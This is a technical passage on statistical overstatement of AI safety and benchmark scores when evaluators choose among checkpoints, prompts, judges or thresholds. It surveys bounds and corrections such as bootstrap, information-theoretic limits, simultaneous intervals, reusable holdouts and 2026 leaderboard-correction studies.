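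Tibshirani and Rosset studied nested models, where each model contains all the predictors of the one before it. They found that if the noise is normal and no predictor has any real effect, choosing among these models by SURE produces fewer than 10 excess degrees of freedom, no matter how many models there are. Each useless predictor lowers the training error by σ² on average but adds 2σ² to the penalty, so SURE tends to rise by σ² at each step and is almost never lowest for a model far along the sequence. Without nesting, the excess keeps growing with the number of models. It is about 42 degrees of freedom for a free choice among all subsets of 100 orthogonal predictors, again with no real effects.

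One of the paper's equations for subset regression omits the covariance between the noise and the selected model's fit to the true means, as Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021) found in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*. That term is zero when there are no real effects, so the omission doesn't affect the bound of 10, but it matters when there are real effects. The original paper concludes that penalized best subset selection has at most 2.29 search degrees of freedom per predictor, or 229 for 100 predictors, but Tibshirani's exact formula gives 319 when every effect is near the selection threshold.

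Cauchois and colleagues derive a replacement bound. If the true model is among the candidates and isn't too small, the excess degrees of freedom are at most a constant times √(p × log M), where p is the number of predictors in the true model and M is the number of models. The paper's main conclusion still holds, with small changes: under suitable conditions, the chosen model does nearly as well as the best candidate.

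The bound of 10 for nested models is only an analogy for checkpoints, and a developer can't use it to correct a score. Checkpoints also come in a natural order, but the bound depends on SURE's penalty, which makes later models less likely to be chosen. An evaluator who compares safe rates applies no penalty to later checkpoints, so if all the checkpoints have the same true rate, the thousandth is as likely to be chosen as the first. Neighbouring checkpoints may make similar errors, which lowers the effective number of candidates, but the overstatement can keep growing as training produces new checkpoints with new errors.

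### Choosing a threshold

Thresholds do have a real bound. Suppose a judge rates each answer for harmfulness, and the evaluator counts an answer as safe if its rating is at or below a cut-off c. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs. Let F(c) be the true safe rate at cut-off c, and Fₙ(c) the safe rate among n independent test answers. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the largest gap between these two curves over all cut-offs at once:

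P(largest Fₙ(c) − F(c) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

This form requires ε to be large enough that the right-hand side is at most one half. Adding up the right-hand side over all positive values of ε gives a limit on the average gap, and this limit holds for every n:

E[largest Fₙ(c) − F(c)] ≤ ½√(π/(2n)) ≈ 0.63/√n

The expected overstatement can't exceed this limit, however the evaluator picks the cut-off. With 400 items the limit is 3.1 points, which is 1.25 times the standard error of a rate near 50% and roughly the search optimism from six independent candidates. The limit stays finite because the cut-offs share nearly all their information. An answer that is safe at one cut-off is also safe at every higher one, so moving the cut-off slightly changes only a few labels.

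The limit applies to one judge whose ratings the evaluator doesn't change, and it covers only increases in the score due to luck. An evaluator who only wanted a high safe rate would raise the cut-off until no answer counted as unsafe. The true score at that cut-off would also be 100%, so the increase would be systematic, and a correction for search optimism wouldn't remove it.

Evaluators usually balance two rates, such as the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Medical researchers do the same when they pick a cut-off for a diagnostic test. The limits for the two rates add up. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, each rate can be overstated by at most 4.4 points on average, and their sum by at most 8.9. These limits are loose when all plausible cut-offs give rates near 100%.

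### Ye's perturbation method

The examples so far assume we know the candidates' true scores. With real data, an analyst has to estimate how strongly the choice depends on noise. In 1998 Ye proposed a way to do this for almost any procedure. The method changes the data slightly, reruns the procedure and measures how much the output changes.

Ye's generalized degrees of freedom add up the sensitivity of each expected fitted value to the true mean of its own observation. With normal noise of constant variance, this equals the covariance definition. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, describe the calculation, which runs as follows for continuous outcomes:

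1. Add a small amount of random noise to every outcome. Hauenstein and colleagues mostly used a quarter of the outcomes' standard deviation.
2. Run the whole procedure on the altered data, including any selection, and save the fitted values.
3. Repeat this many times with new noise.
4. For each observation, fit a straight line that predicts its fitted value from its altered outcome. The slope is the sensitivity.
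5. Add up the slopes.

The procedure can be a black box. *Global q-dependent inverse transforms of intensity autocorrelation data* (2025) used these steps to find the degrees of freedom of a nonlinear fit for which counting parameters doesn't work.

The same idea applies to a winner. If the candidates have independent normal errors with the same standard error s, the covariance formula becomes

search optimism = s² × Σ (rate at which candidate k's chance of selection rises with its true score)

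With two equal candidates and a standard error of 1.5 points, raising one candidate's true score by a tenth of a point raises its chance of selection by about 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying that rate, 0.188 per point, by the number of candidates and the error variance (1.5²) gives 0.85 points, as before. An analyst could estimate these rates by repeatedly adding small amounts of noise to the scores and choosing again. If the errors are correlated, the calculation must also include how each candidate's chance of selection changes with the other candidates' scores.

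Working with the labels on individual answers is harder because each is either "safe" or "harmful", so the analyst can only flip some of them. In tests on yes-or-no data, Hauenstein and colleagues found that the result depended on how many labels they flipped at once, and for two of the five types of model it varied by a factor of two. They recommend cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, because it requires less computation and is more robust. Ye's method took 25,000 model fits to produce a stable estimate for one data set of 250 continuous outcomes.

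Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, are more favourable. They flipped a few labels at a time until they had flipped each one once, then repeated the cycle. For small neural networks, they found this more stable than a cross-validation estimate. The two papers may disagree partly because Zhou and Landsittel flipped at most 10% of the labels at a time and studied only one type of model.

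Neither result is very reassuring for a safety test with almost no failures. If 2 of 400 answers are labeled harmful, flipping 20 labels at random raises that number to about 22 and lowers the safe rate from 99.5% to about 94.5%. A selection rule may behave very differently on the flipped labels than on the original ones.

### Adding noise to the selection

Harris (2016), in *Prediction error after model search*, also adds noise, but uses it to make two copies of the data, one for selecting a model and one for estimating its error. If y is the original data and ω is normal noise whose variance is α times that of the data, the selection copy is y + ω and the estimation copy is y − ω/α. When the noise in y is also normal, the two copies are independent, even though both come from the same observations.

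For safety scores, the evaluator would add noise to every candidate's score, choose the candidate with the highest noisy score, and report the second copy of that candidate's score. The reported number is unbiased for whichever configuration the noisy selection picks, a property that an average correction for search optimism lacks.

This correction makes the reported score less precise. With α equal to 1, the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 1.5, the same as if the evaluator had held back half of the 400 items. A smaller α makes the noisy choice more like the original one but increases the standard error, which reaches 3.4 points when α is 0.25.

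Harris estimates the error of the original, noise-free selection by using a small α and averaging over many draws of ω. The method doesn't need a formula for the selection rule, but a computer has to apply the rule to every noisy copy. The theory also assumes the noise variance is known.

### The bootstrap

Tibshirani and Rosset estimate excess optimism with a bootstrap, which simulates new data from an estimate based on the real data. The analyst picks a model by SURE, treats its fitted values as the true means, and adds fresh noise to them to create, for example, 1,000 artificial data sets. The analyst then repeats the entire selection on each data set and fits the chosen model. The covariance between the fitted values and the artificial outcomes, divided by σ², gives the total degrees of freedom. Subtracting the average degrees of freedom that SURE assigns to the chosen models leaves the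 excess degrees of freedom.

In their simulations, which used 10 to 5,000 observations, this worked well when there were no real effects and less well in large data sets with weak effects. In those data sets the estimate of the total degrees of freedom was far too low, but the estimate of the excess was still reasonably accurate, apparently because similar errors cancelled in the subtraction.

An evaluator with a full score table can use a simpler version. The computer draws 400 items from the table with replacement and keeps every candidate's result on each drawn item, which preserves the correlations between candidates. It picks the winner on the drawn items and subtracts the winner's score in the original table from its score on the drawn items. The average difference over many repetitions is an estimate of search optimism, and the evaluator subtracts it from the published score.

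This estimate is too small when the candidates are nearly tied. As Berman and colleagues explain, standard resampling is unreliable at a tie. The bootstrap treats the differences in the original table as real, although some are due to chance. For two equal, independent candidates, it estimates search optimism at 0.40 standard errors on average, when the true value is 0.56. For the 20 independent checkpoints, it would remove about 2.0 points of the 2.8-point overstatement. More test items don't help, because the estimate and the true overstatement shrink at the same rate. One remedy is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws fewer items than the table contains.

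A correction that removes the bias can still make the score less accurate, because the correction is noisy. In simulated product experiments, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best in every case. The chosen option's uncorrected score had the least bias when the options differed a lot, while a form of data splitting gave the least bias when they were similar.

### Repeating the selection

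Ye's method, Harris's method and the bootstrap all require knowing what the evaluator would have chosen with different data. A saved table of scores is enough if the evaluator's rule was to always choose the highest-scoring candidate from a fixed list. A computer can repeat that choice thousands of times in seconds, without new answers from the model.

Repeating an automated prompt tuner's search takes more computation. The tuner reads the failures of one prompt, writes another, and continues until it reaches a set limit. On altered data it may write prompts that it never tried in the original run, so the saved table has no results for them. If one run tests 50 prompts on 400 items, it needs 20,000 answers, and repeating it 100 times needs two million. A developer who keeps the code, the models and the settings can still do this, because the tuner's code defines the selection rule.

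There is no such code for a person's judgement. The evaluator who rewrote the judge's instructions can't say reliably what they would have changed if they had read fifty other answers. Asking them to repeat the work on altered data wouldn't reproduce the original choice, because they now know which fault they found the first time. A colleague who hasn't seen the data wouldn't know about that fault, but would apply a different judgement.

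## What theory can say when the search was not recorded

An informal search leaves one data set and one choice but no selection rule, so nobody can compute the covariances that determine search optimism. Theory can still bound the overstatement, but every bound needs some other assumption in place of the missing rule.

### Forking paths

Counting the runs is the obvious replacement, but even an honest count can be too low, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They discuss p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect), but their argument applies to any reported number.

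Let y be the data and φ the details of an analysis, such as which cases to drop and which groups to compare. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually compute a single result, T(y; φ(y)), and choose φ after seeing the data. With different data they would have chosen different details, which would have seemed just as reasonable. Gelman and Loken doubt that fishing, where a researcher computes a result for many versions of φ and reports the best one, is common.

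One of their examples is a pair of psychology papers on the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and found that women at peak fertility wore red or pink more often. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and found a difference in voting intentions between single and married women. Neither team had registered its choices in advance. Each could truthfully say that it had followed the literature and had not searched for a significant result, because "whatever route you take seems predetermined" to someone who sees only one data set.

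The same thing can happen in a safety test with a single run. Suppose 2.5% of a model's answers describe a crime in a historical setting and another 2.5% describe one in fiction. An evaluator reads 400 answers, notices which type is more common, decides that it is harmless, and writes the judge's instructions to exempt it. The evaluator then runs the judge once, so an accurate log would list one configuration. Each type averages 10 answers, but whichever type is more common in the sample averages 11.8 and the other averages 8.2. The judge counts only the less common type as harmful, so the score is too high by an average of 1.8 answers in 400, or 0.45 points. The exemption also raises the true score by 2.5 points, but that is a systematic difference.

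This argument shows that a count can be too low, but not by how much. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would matter little if the real differences and samples were large and the measurements precise.

An evaluator might reply that they would have made the same choice with any data. Gelman and Loken find this implausible from researchers who could have registered their plan and didn't. They have more sympathy for researchers who admit that different data would have led to a different analysis but say they should report what they found. Those researchers, however, have to give up the p-value and combine the result with a prior, a judgement made beforehand about which effects are plausible. For a safety score, the evaluator would then rely on a prior that others could dispute instead of an unknown selection rule.

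### Bounding the bias by information

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, found a limit that holds for any selection rule, including one that nobody can describe. Let T be the chosen configuration, X the list of all the candidates' scores, and σ the typical size of the error in one score. Then

|E(reported score − true score)| ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T; X))

I(T; X), the mutual information between the choice T and the scores X, measures how much knowing the scores would reduce uncertainty about which configuration the evaluator will choose. The true scores are fixed, so only the noise in X contributes. If the evaluator chooses by price alone, both the mutual information and the bias are zero. If the scores fully determine the choice, the mutual information equals the entropy of the choice, which is at most log m for m candidates. The formula uses natural logarithms,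 so one bit is 0.693 nats.

The proof uses the fact that a score's average can shift only if its distribution changes by some minimum amount. Suppose that when the evaluator chooses candidate k, its score is on average Δ too high. The distribution of its score in those cases must then differ from its usual distribution by at least Δ²/(2σ²) units of information. Averaging this bound over the candidates limits the average of Δ², and therefore the average of Δ.

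A choice that carries at most three bits (2.08 nats) can shift the expected score by at most √(2 × 2.08) ≈ 2.04 times σ. For 400 yes-or-no items, σ is at most 2.5 points, so the limit is about 5.1 points. Three bits is also the entropy of a free choice among eight equally good candidates. The table compares the limit with the average overstatement from choosing the best of that many independent candidates.

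| Bits | Equally good candidates | Limit on the overstatement (points) | Overstatement if errors are independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3 | 8.1 |

The σ of 2.5 points is the worst case, which occurs when the true rate is 50%. Only upward errors cause overstatement, and for true rates above 50% they are no more spread out than a bell curve with the score's own standard error. So if every candidate has a true rate of at least 90%, σ can be 1.5 points, and the limit on overstatement for three bits is 3.1 points. The limit stops being useful near 100%. At a true rate of 99.5% it is 0.72 points, but a score can't be more than 0.5 points too high because it can't exceed 100%.

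The limit can also be far too high for other reasons. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, the analyst uses one estimate to decide which of the others to report. The choice then carries a lot of information about the noise in that first estimate but none about the noise in the reported one, so the bias is zero.

The limit, like search optimism itself, applies to an average over repetitions. Russo and Zou prove a similar limit on the typical size of the error in a single reported score, but its constant is just under 36. With three bits and 400 items, that limit would allow an error of more than 100 points.

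### Can anyone justify three bits?

The bits in the formula measure how much the final choice would vary with the random sample, which depends on how close the candidates were. An evaluator cannot look this number up or infer it from the amount of text read. Fifty answers contain thousands of bits of text, most of which have no effect on the choice. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better. As that candidate's advantage grew, the choice became more predictable, and both the entropy of the choice and the bias fell. An evaluator who knew how predictable the choice was would already know much about the missing selection rule.

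In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) propose a way to count bits after the search is over. They imagine a referee who knows everything humanity knew when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The researcher must describe the model well enough for this referee to reproduce it. The referee has learned nothing from the test set, so anything the test set contributed must be in the description, and the description's length limits how far the model can have adapted to the test.

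They tried this on two image-recognition models with 50,000 test images. The descriptions took between 362 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew an influential earlier model. For one model with a measured error rate of 4.49%, the resulting limit on the true error rate ranged from 7.39% to 9.49%. This limit is informative only because the test was so large. For a safety test with 400 items, Russo and Zou's formula would allow a shift of 56 points at 362 bits.

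Describing the settings of a safety test takes fewer bits than describing a new model. If the referee has a numbered list of eight judge instructions, naming one takes three bits. If the evaluator instead adds ten new words to the instructions, describing them takes 100 bits at 10 bits per word, one of the rates Arora and Zhang use for English, and the allowed shift is 29 points. The real figure is surely much lower, because an evaluator's wording comes mostly from habit and from faults that would show up in any sample of answers, but nobody can measure how much lower from a single choice.

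The referee must also know nothing that the field has learned from the test set. Arora and Zhang would not let a researcher just name a training technique invented after the test set was released, because the technique may have become popular by doing well on that test. The same caution applies to a safety test that has been in public use for years. If a judge wording became standard partly because it gave good scores on that test, an evaluator may adopt it without looking at any data, but the resulting score still reflects some of the earlier selection.

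Counting a choice as three bits is easy to defend when the choice came from a short list that existed before the test, but it is a guess when someone rewrote the judge prompt after reading the answers.

### Protecting every candidate at once

An evaluator who can declare every configuration they might have chosen doesn't need to explain how they chose. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) developed this idea for regression in *Valid post-selection inference*. They wanted confidence intervals that stay valid when an analyst selects predictors by a formal algorithm, by looking at plots, by second thoughts at the end, or by a mixture of these.

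Their solution is to make the intervals wide enough for all the possible models simultaneously. The key step is one they describe as trivial: whatever the analyst selects, its error cannot be larger than the largest error among everything available. For safety scores, let Xₖ be candidate k's score, pₖ its true score and sₖ its standard error. Find a multiplier c such that

P(Xₖ − pₖ ≤ c × sₖ for every candidate k) ≥ 95%

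Because the chosen configuration is one of these candidates, we can be 95% confident that its true score is at least its reported score minus c standard errors, even if the evaluator deliberately picked the candidate whose score chance inflated most.

For a single configuration fixed in advance, the multiplier c is 1.64. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the lower limit is 2.5 points below the score. For more candidates, one can again divide the 5% error allowance equally among them. With 20 candidates, c rises to 2.81 and the lower limit is 4.2 points below the score. An analyst with a score table can get a lower limit closer to the score by accounting for the correlations between the candidates' errors. If the 20 errors have a correlation of 0.8, c is about 2.4 and the lower limit is 3.5 points below the score.

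The correction grows slowly with the number of configurations. Ten checkpoints, five prompt templates, four judges and five thresholds make 1,000 configurations, for which c is 3.89 and the lower limit is 5.8 points below the score. The evaluator doesn't have to run all 1,000, or remember which ones they ran.

The list of candidates has to be fixed without using the test results, because a list drawn up afterwards can itself depend on the data. If nobody wrote a list in time, the testing program can sometimes supply one. If its code predates the test and it offered only certain options, those options are the full list of candidates, even if nobody thought of them that way at the time. Free-text instructions have no such fixed set of options. Ten new words at 10 bits each give 2¹⁰⁰ possible instructions, and a margin that covers a search over all of them would be about 12 standard errors,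 or 18 points.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are too wide for most actual selection procedures. An evaluator who chose a configuration by price gets the same wide intervals as one who searched for the highest score. This is hard to avoid if the method has to work for every selection rule. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that protecting against every way of selecting a model is equivalent to protecting all the models at once. The original method also assumes normal errors with constant variance, which safe-or-harmful labels don't have. The 2018 paper uses a form of the bootstrap instead.

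These intervals give a lower limit on the true score rather than a corrected score. A lower limit is arguably more useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Limiting what the evaluator can see

An organisation can also limit the number of bits by design. Suppose a colleague keeps the test set and the evaluator proposes one configuration at a time. The colleague says only whether the score reached a target, and they stop at the first yes or after seven tries. The first yes can come on any of the seven tries or not at all, so only eight histories are possible. The final choice can therefore carry at most three bits about the test set, however the evaluator chooses the proposals.

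*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general principle. If a fixed analysis would mislead with probability β, and the analyst has seen at most k bits from the held-out data, then the analysis they choose misleads with probability at most 2ᵏ × β.

Their best-known method, Thresholdout, is also called the reusable holdout. The analyst can examine one part of the data freely but can reach the held-out part only through a program. For each proposed analysis, the program compares the average results on the two parts, using a threshold with random noise added. If the averages differ by less than the threshold, it returns the one from the open part, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average, also with noise added, and deducts one from a budget. The program stops answering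 when the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on pure noise. Each part of the data had 10,000 observations of 10,000 variables, with labels assigned at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both parts, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its reported accuracy was over 63% with an ordinary held-out set, but stayed close to the true 50% with Thresholdout. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

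The number of analyses can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if few of them overfit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the main restriction is that the method can handle only quadratically many bad hypotheses. For a safety test, the constants are a bigger problem. The theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out items to guarantee errors below 5 points with 95% confidence for 20 configurations and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and say the proof's values are "not intended for direct application".

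In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on hidden data. If a new entry beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, there can be only about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, so a few numbers describe the whole history. Blum and Hardt base their proof on the number of bits in that description.

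With k entries and n test items, the error of the published best score is at most of the order (log k / n)^(1/3). Publishing every score can produce errors of the order √(k/n), which is much worse when k is large. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the error further with a randomised version. The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts, because the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

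Blum and Hardt tried an attack in which a participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, publishing every score made the final entry look far better than chance, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as expected from the best of that many random guesses. On 1,785 real competition submissions, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the organisers' own system, so it did little harm to honest participants. But its formal guarantee is weak for small tests. For 20 entries and 400 items, the theorem allows an error of about 42 points even with the best margin.

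Neither method can repair a search that has already happened, but some unrecorded searches may have been fairly harmless. Blum and Hardt point out that people who respond only when a new result is clearly better than the old one are in effect following the Ladder. An evaluator might therefore argue that they ignored small differences and changed course only for large ones.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this argument weakens when a test reports several criteria. An entry scored on one criterion reveals information only if it sets a new record. When there are several criteria, many more entries reveal information, because an entry can be the best under some weighting of the criteria without being the best overall. The required test size still grows only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed. But if the number of criteria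 is proportional to log k, the required size grows with √k, which is no better than answering every query.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task results of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attacker's entry ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials in the first version and 95% in the second. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

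Safety tests tend to be of the second kind, since evaluators see separate results for each type of harm, check how often the model refuses harmless requests, and often read the answers too. The evaluator who rewrote the judge's instructions after reading fifty answers saw far more than either method would have revealed.

### A break-even count

Without a rule, a list or a protocol, a reader can still estimate how large a search would have to be for luck alone to explain a result. Suppose a developer claims an improvement of 4 points over a known earlier score, and the new score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The improvement is then 2.67 standard errors. On average, the best of 100 equally good, independent candidates scores 2.51 standard errors too high, and the best of 200 scores 2.75 too high. The break-even count is therefore about 160 candidates.

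This number assumes independent errors. Russo and Zou's limit gives a smaller number that holds for any correlation and any selection rule. The information in a choice among K candidates is at most log K, so luck can produce an average gain of g points only if

σ × √(2 log K) ≥ g, which means K ≥ exp(g²/(2σ²))

For a gain of 4 points and a σ of 1.5, K must be more than about 35. Equivalently, the choice must carry at least 5.1 bits of information about the noise.

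| Claimed improvement (points) | Independent, equally good candidates needed | Fewest that the logarithmic limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | about 160 | 36 |
| 5 | about 1,400 | 259 |

A reader can compare these numbers with what they know about how the developer works. An automated prompt tuner can easily try 160 configurations. A person who rewrites judge instructions by hand probably doesn't try that many, although the count has to include configurations they would have tried if the data had been different. An improvement of 2 points deserves little trust, because seven configurations are enough to produce it.

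The number of candidates needed to explain the gain by luck depends heavily on how correlated their errors are. If the correlation is 0.8 and the earlier score comes from the same items, the part of the error that can favour one candidate over another is only 0.67 points. Four points is about six times that, so it would take hundreds of millions of candidates to produce it by luck, though the bell curve behind this estimate is no longer reliable that far out with 400 items. Without a score table, a reader can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

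For these reasons, the break-even count is a sensitivity check, not a correction. It assumes that nothing improved and estimates how much searching would then be needed to produce the score. It doesn't show how much searching took place, so it can't determine how much to subtract from the score. The deflated Sharpe ratio has the same limitation in finance. It discounts an investment strategy's past returns according to the number of strategies tried, so analysts need an estimate of that number to use it.

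A search below the break-even count doesn't prove that an improvement is real either. The count concerns averages, and a single search can be luckier than average. The best score among 20 equally good, independent candidates is at least 4 points too high about 7% of the time. If developers tend to publish the searches that went well, readers will see such cases more than 7% of the time.

The count also doesn't cover systematic differences, which can change a score even when the evaluator tries only one candidate. The evaluator who rewrote the judge's instructions raised the score from 91% to 94%. According to the table, an evaluator would have to try 28 independent candidates to gain 3 points by luck alone. The number would be higher here because the judge labelled the same answers under both sets of instructions, and the errors are strongly correlated. Luck in the choice of wording is therefore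 unlikely to explain most of the increase. Either the old instructions were too strict or the new ones are too lenient, and these calculations can't show which.

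## Tests of corrections and safeguards on language-model benchmarks

To check whether a correction works, researchers need the true score, or at least a score from items that played no part in the choice. Four studies from 2026 met this requirement for language models by using simulated benchmarks, real test items that had been set aside, or questions whose true answers were already known.

### Correcting the top score on a leaderboard

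Public leaderboards make a convenient test case because many of them come with a full score table. Xu and colleagues correct the top score with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, the variant that draws fewer items than the table contains. They call the resulting report RULER. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that 173 AI systems have tried to fix. The calculation runs as follows:

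1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random with replacement, and keep every system's result on each drawn task. (The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.)
2. Score and rank all the systems on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner of this draw, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

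Xu and colleagues subtract this estimate of search optimism from the top score. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so chance gaps in the original table matter less and systems that are really tied are more likely to look tied. For two equal, independent systems, drawing all 500 tasks would recover 71% of the search optimism on average, and drawing 268 would recover 81%. A much smaller draw would recover nearly all of it but blur real differences. In one simulation, the better of two systems led by 10 points, so there was almost no search optimism to correct, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points with 268 tasks and 0.82 with 41.

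Xu and colleagues tested the method on 14 real benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, used one half to pick the winner and calculate the correction, and scored the winner on the other half. They averaged the winner's error over 200 such splits for each benchmark. Across the benchmarks, the average size of this error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. (Search optimism is about 1.41 times as large with half the tasks, so a full leaderboard would have a smaller error to begin with.)

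The improvement was uneven. On an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed 4.6 points of that error. On two benchmarks with a clear leader, the correction made the error larger. One of these, a customer-service test where the leader succeeds 98% of the time, most resembles a typical safety score among the benchmarks in the set. The winner's score there was 0.2 points too high, and the correction subtracted 0.6.

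To check their method against known true scores, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results and generated 100 artificial benchmarks from it. The table compares their method with three alternatives. Empirical Bayes pulls every score toward the overall pattern of scores. The half-split method picks winners on one half of the tasks, measures how far their scores fall on the other half, scales the drop to the full number of tasks, and subtracts it. The last column gives the root-mean-square error.

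| Correction | Average error of the winner's score (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes did little, probably because the 173 systems differ so widely that it treats most of the leader's advantage as real.

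The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85% of the average error but only about a fifth of the typical error. Most of the remaining error is ordinary chance in a single score. The scatter around the average error grew slightly, from about 1.4 to 1.5 points. The correction shrinks as the winner's lead grows, and a lucky winner tends to have a larger lead, so the correction tends to be smaller when luck contributed more to the score.

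On the real leaderboards, the corrections ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on the 50-task instruction-following test. The correction lowered the two tied top scores on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

These corrections depend on choices that the score table does not determine. Xu and colleagues fixed the power at 0.9 in advance, and every smaller power they tried, down to 0.4, gave a larger correction on all 14 benchmarks. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the correction rose from 1.12 to 1.91 points. The 0.9-point correction above is lower because it averages over the two tied places. On the customer-service test whose leader scored 98%, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when they allowed errors to be correlated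 across related tasks. A safety test with many variants of the same request would also raise the question of whether to allow for correlated errors.

A leaderboard's table also contains only the systems that teams chose to submit. Xu and colleagues say that adaptive submissions and selective reporting can add bias. Suppose each team tries ten versions of its system on the public tasks and submits the best one. Each column of the table then includes some search optimism, and anyone who resamples the table will count that optimism as skill. A published safety score is usually like one of these columns, reported without the results of the other nine versions.

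### Bias or a different target?

Automated prompt search creates candidate prompts as it runs. Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN, a method applied after the search ends. It freezes the shortlist of prompts the search kept and scores them on items the search did not use.

SIREN splits those items at random into two halves. It uses the scores on one half to set a weight for each prompt, then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. The reported number is the mean over ten splits. To compute a confidence interval without rerunning the search, SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the result, both through the held-out scores and through its effect on the weights. It multiplies each contribution by a random draw from a normal distribution, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the sums shows how much the estimate would vary with new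 items.

The weights are used because the theory behind the interval requires a choice that changes smoothly. Picking a single winner produces a jump whenever two prompts are nearly tied, as best subset selection does in regression. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell to 89.8% near ties with a single winner and stayed above 93% with weights.

In another simulation, every prompt was equally good, so a weighted mix and a single winner had the same true score. Reporting the best score from 50 prompts on 500 items overstated that true score by 4.3 points on average. The usual 95% interval contained the true score 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, it was too high. Intervals centered on SIREN's estimate contained the true score 94–95% of the time.

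The main experiment used real prompt searches on the math and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of search on 11 open models at four budgets, for 176 combinations in total. They compared SIREN with three simpler ways of reporting a result:

- the winning prompt's score on all the items
- the score on one half of the items for the prompt that won on the other half
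- the average of that held-out score over ten splits

Measured against a common reference, the mean absolute error was 0.24 points for SIREN and 1.85 points for the winner's score. But the reference is the score of SIREN's own weighted mix of prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the prompt's score (a "softmax" with temperature 1), and scores lie between 0 and 1. If one of ten prompts scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best one gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others gets 9.9%. The mix then scores 31.1%, so an accurate score of 40% for the best prompt would count as 8.9 points too high.

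In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead compare each method with its own target. For the winner's score, the target is the performance of a rule that always picks the top prompt.

| Reported number | Mean absolute error, common reference | Mean absolute error, own target | Average error, own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on all items | 1.85 | 0.22 | +0.22 |
| One held-out half | 1.67 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
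| Ten held-out halves, averaged | 1.30 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.05 |

Measured against its own target, the winner's score looks as accurate as SIREN. It also correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 165 of the 176 combinations, the same number as SIREN, compared with 109 when measured against the common reference.

This doesn't show that reporting the winner is safe, because the "fresh" items are redraws from the same score table, and each prompt's true score is its average in that table. Any luck the winner had with those items therefore counts as real ability. The remaining 0.22 points are a form of regret, which arises when a redraw leads to choosing a prompt with a lower average. The same setup makes held-out scores look too low, since a prompt that beats its own average on one half of a fixed table must fall below it on the other half.

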